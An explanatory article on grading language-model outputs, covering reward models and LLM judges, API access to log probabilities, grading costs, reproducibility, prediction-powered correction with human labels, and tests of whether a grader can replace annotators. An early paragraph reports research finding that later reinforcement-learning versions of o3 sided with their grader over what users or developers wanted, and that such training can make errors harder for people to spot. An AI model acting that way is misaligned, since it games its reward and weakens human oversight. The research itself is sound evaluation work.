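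A developer who uses separate graders for training and evaluation, but has only one excellent reward model, must use a worse one for one of the two. For evaluation, independence from training can matter more than accuracy. Given enough prompts, a weaker grader with mostly random errors still ranks systems correctly, while a better grader that the developer has optimized against consistently favors the system trained on it.

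It is hard to ensure that a judge is independent of the system it evaluates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of language models for evaluation and never building a tested system on it. It also suggests letting several judges vote and excluding any that share a lineage with the tested system. But lineage is often unclear because developers train models on text and labels from other companies' models, and Pombal and colleagues say that how to measure such relatedness is an open question.

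Changing the grader may also not be enough if the model has learned to work out what any grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. When users or developers wanted something other than what the models had been taught their grader rewarded, later versions sided more with the grader. Human votes on a sample of answers from before and after training are the most direct check, if people can see the errors. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice, so difficult questions need expert voters or verified answers to check against.

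## What does each grader need in access, computing and human labels?

An evaluator can't run every grader on every model, because graders need different things from it:

| Grader | Access needed | Tokens the model writes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | log probability of every token in a text the evaluator supplies | none |
| Verdict probability | probabilities of the possible verdicts at one position | one or a few |
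| Scalar reward model | usually the model's weights | none |
| Judge that reasons | the written reply | hundreds or thousands |

### Log probabilities from commercial models

Fu and colleagues could compute GPTScore on GPT-3 because OpenAI's Completions interface returned the log probability of each token in text the user supplied. OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models from that study, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, in January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for their three replacements. The newer chat interface returns log probabilities only for tokens the model generates, according to EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's reference guide. Scoring the likelihood of an existing text therefore requires a model with open weights.

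Verdict probabilities are still available, but not from OpenAI's strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. If the judge reasons, the evaluator has to use its written verdict or average the results of many runs, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4.

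Access can also change from one model to the next. EvoLink lists log probabilities as available for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 but not for GPT-5.5 or 5.6. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that GPT-5.2 began to return server errors when they asked for the probabilities of two or more candidate tokens. They could still get the probability of the token the model wrote, but the usual yes-or-no score needs the probabilities of both "yes" and "no".

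Open weights avoid these restrictions if the evaluator has enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and fits on one data-center GPU. NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter reward model would take up 1,100 GB, which requires at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB each. Open weights are also becoming the main option for developers who want to train their own grader. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

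### The cost of grading 100,000 answers

The estimates below assume a 300-token question, a 500-token answer and 200 tokens of judge instructions. They also assume that a judge that reasons writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which the evaluator pays for as output. The prices come from APIYI, a reseller. In September 2026 it listed GPT-6 Sol at a promotional $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50.

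The estimates for open models are based on a rented GPU that costs $3 an hour and performs 200 trillion operations per second. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model reads 12,500 tokens per second. Writing is slower, at an assumed 5,000 tokens per second across many answers generated at once.

| Grader | Cost of 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Likelihood score, open 8B model | $5 |
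| Scalar reward model, 8B | $5 |
| Scalar reward model, 70B | $47 |
| Generative reward model, 8B, with reasoning | $23 |
| GPT-6 Sol, verdict probability | $402 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 100-token explanation | $600 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | $2,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning | $6,000 |
| A person, two minutes per answer at $30 an hour | $100,000 |

For example, 100 million input tokens cost $400 with GPT-6 Sol. Generating a single verdict token per answer adds $2, and reasoning adds $2,000. Comparing each answer with a fixed one instead, in both orders and with reasoning, costs $5,200 in total.

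The GPU figures could easily be off by a factor of three, but the small reward model would still be far cheaper than any of the hosted judges. The largest uncertainty in the judges' costs is the length of their reasoning. At 5,000 tokens per answer, GPT-6 Sol would cost $10,400.

These differences hardly matter for a small evaluation. Grading 500 answers with GPT-6 Sol and reasoning costs $12, which is less than paying an engineer to set up a reward model. The differences matter when a developer grades every answer a product gives, or picks the best of 32 answers to each prompt. Cost can also limit research. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments and names cost as the obstacle to collecting more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the researchers stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because of its cost.

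### Repeating an evaluation later

A scalar reward model with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. Hosted judges are less stable. *Relative Bias* (2025) warns that randomness in generation makes judges' results hard to reproduce, and that rewording or reformatting the input can change them. Evaluators used to reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token, but OpenAI now tells developers to remove that setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons.

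Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Studies described above used all four as judges, and most researchers will no longer be able to repeat those studies exactly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

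When the judge changes, scores on an absolute scale are likely to shift more than preferences between two answers, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). An evaluator who tracks an average rating over time should therefore have the old and new judges grade the same answers before switching.

A grader with fixed weights can still become less accurate, because the answers it grades change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, including whether trained judges are future-proof. A reward model from 2024 may give old answers the same scores as before and still misjudge the style of newer models. Gulati and Wunder advise revalidating a score after any change to the model, the data or the way of running it.

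### Correcting the average with human labels

Human labels can do more than show how good a grader is. They can also correct its average score, by a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average grader score on the unlabeled answers + average of (human score − grader score) on the labeled answers

Suppose a judge gives 9,900 answers an average score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. People label another 100 answers, drawn at random, and give them an average of 0.62, while the judge gives the same 100 an average of 0.70. The judge's scores are therefore 0.08 too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.74 − 0.08 = 0.66. This is higher than the human average of 0.62 because the judge scored the 100 labeled answers slightly lower than the rest.

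The correction removes the grader's average bias, but it can add noise if the grader is poor. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that gives the grader a weight λ:

estimate = average human score + λ × (average grader score on unlabeled answers − average grader score on labeled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the previous formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.64. When there are many unlabeled answers, the best λ is the covariance of the human and grader scores divided by the variance of the grader's scores.

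This version suits reward models and likelihood scores, which aren't on the same scale as human labels. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the estimate, because the two grader averages are subtracted from each other. Doubling every score halves the best λ, which cancels the doubling.

With the best λ, the error variance is

variance = (variance of human scores / n) × (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

where n is the number of labeled answers, N is the number of unlabeled ones, and r is the Pearson correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores. As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 − r², so n labels do the work of n / (1 − r²):

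| r | Variance that remains | 100 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

A grader with a correlation of 0.5, about average for GPT-4o in JUDGE-BENCH, therefore saves only a quarter of the labels. Having few unlabeled answers also reduces the benefit. With a correlation of 0.8 but only 400 unlabeled answers, 100 labels give the same precision as 205 labels without a grader.

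The relevant r is the correlation among answers from the system being evaluated. A correlation over answers from many systems is often higher, because it also reflects how well the grader tells strong systems from weak ones, which is easy. The evaluator also needs a labeled sample for each system, since a grader may score one system too high and another too low. The labels have to come from a random sample and can't include any used to train or tune the grader. For instance, the roughly 80 ratings that AutoMetrics uses to weight its graders can't also be used for the correction, because the combined grader will fit them unusually well.

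Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that uses the same data and treats the grader as a black box has a lower variance. They also report that earlier studies with language-model judges rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The simplest way to do this is to work backward from the judge's overall pass rate. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 70% overall, the true share of good answers is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 67%. This calculation fails if the error rates were measured on answers from a different system whose mistakes are easier to spot.

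### Why correction may save at most half the labels

A grader that is weaker than the systems it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Under the judge's key, A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 correct answers and on 15 wrong ones. B scores 85, because it agrees on only 5 wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and every system is right wherever the judge is right.

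Human labels can correct the judge's bias, but using the judge then saves little labeling. Dorner and colleagues prove that r², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, is at most 0.5 when the judge scores at least half of a system's answers correctly but its accuracy is no higher than the share of answers that are good. The corrected estimate is then at best as precise as one from twice as many human labels without the judge, however many unlabeled answers the judge scores.

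An example shows why. A system gives 90 good answers out of 100, and three judges each score 10 of the 100 wrongly:

| Judge's errors | r² | 100 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| Marks 10 good answers as bad | 0.44 | 180 |
| Marks 5 good answers as bad and 5 bad ones as good | 0.20 | 125 |
| Marks all 10 bad answers as good | 0 | 100 |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time. Even the most useful one is wrong about half of the 20 answers it flags as bad. The least useful one rates every answer as good, so its ratings provide no information. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show how many human labels a grader will save.

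The proof assumes that the true score is yes or no, that the labeled answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased. The most important assumption is that the judge makes errors at least as often as the system it evaluates. This is natural when an older model judges a newer one on a task where judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the system's errors, the limit rises to 2/ε, so with a judge that makes half as many errors, each label could be worth up to four labels without the judge.

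Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no judgments, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B instead increased the saving in every case. The factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is only 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge.

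### Does the limit apply to reward models?

The limit for prediction-powered inference also applies to reward models, because the mathematics doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graders that output any number between 0 and 1, if the agreement is calculated after converting each score into the probability that the answer is good. An evaluator can convert a reward model's scores in this way.

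The assumption about errors is less certain. A reward model doesn't answer the question itself, so an evaluator can't infer its accuracy from a comparison of model generations. According to Dorner and colleagues, a grader can beat the limit when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialized evaluator. Reward models are built for the second situation.

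On chat preferences, the assumption usually fails, because a typical system wins about half of its comparisons and the best graders on PPE match voters about 67% of the time, which is higher than b. Even so, these graders add little. If a system wins half its comparisons and the grader's errors are evenly spread, r is 2 × 0.67 − 1 = 0.34, and 100 votes combined with the grader's scores are only as informative as 113 votes alone. The reward model trained on Reddit stories, with 78% agreement, would raise this to 146. A grader would have to match about 85% of votes to make 100 votes as informative as 200.

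The limit doesn't apply to human ratings from 1 to 5, because they aren't yes-or-no scores. For these ratings, the saving depends only on r, and a grader with r above 0.71 cuts the number of labels needed by more than half. Giving a judge a verified reference answer can also make judging easier than doing the task. Experts have to spend time writing references, but these can be reused for every later system, while the labels for a correction have to be collected again for each one.

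### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

Correction requires people to keep labeling a sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a grader can replace people altogether. The test needs labels from at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one person at a time. For each item, it checks whether the grader or that person comes closer to the labels of the others. For categories, closeness is the share of matching labels, and for ratings, it is the typical distance. Ties count for both sides. The grader beats the person if

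share of items where the grader is at least as close > share where the person is at least as close − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for testing several people, the grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

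Suppose an expert is closer to the other experts on 20 of 100 items, the grader is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the expert's share is 85% and the grader's is 80%. The test subtracts ε from the expert's share before comparing the two. With ε = 0.2, the grader is ahead by 0.15 and counts as beating the expert (p = 0.007). With ε = 0.1, it is ahead by only 0.05, which could be chance (p = 0.2). The choice of ε can therefore decide the result, so an evaluator should fix it before looking at the data.

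Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. On 77% of MT-Bench items, GPT-4o was at least as close to the other experts' labels as a randomly chosen expert was, but it didn't significantly beat any of the three experts. This may be partly because each item had only about two labels, so the test usually compared GPT-4o and the expert with just one other person. Adding four labeled examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval.

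An evaluator can apply the test directly to a reward model if the labels are preferences, since the response with the higher score counts as the model's choice. If the labels are ratings, the evaluator first has to convert the model's scores to the human scale, using labels that aren't part of the test. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal grader predicts the majority vote or the average rating. This suits reward models and learned metrics trained on many people's judgments.

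*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for cases where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's label. The grader passes if this raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

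Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. When each model used its best prompt, the rate was 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100. On the one dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

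The test is uninformative when human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

Both tests combine answers from every system in the data, so a grader could pass them and still favor one company's style.
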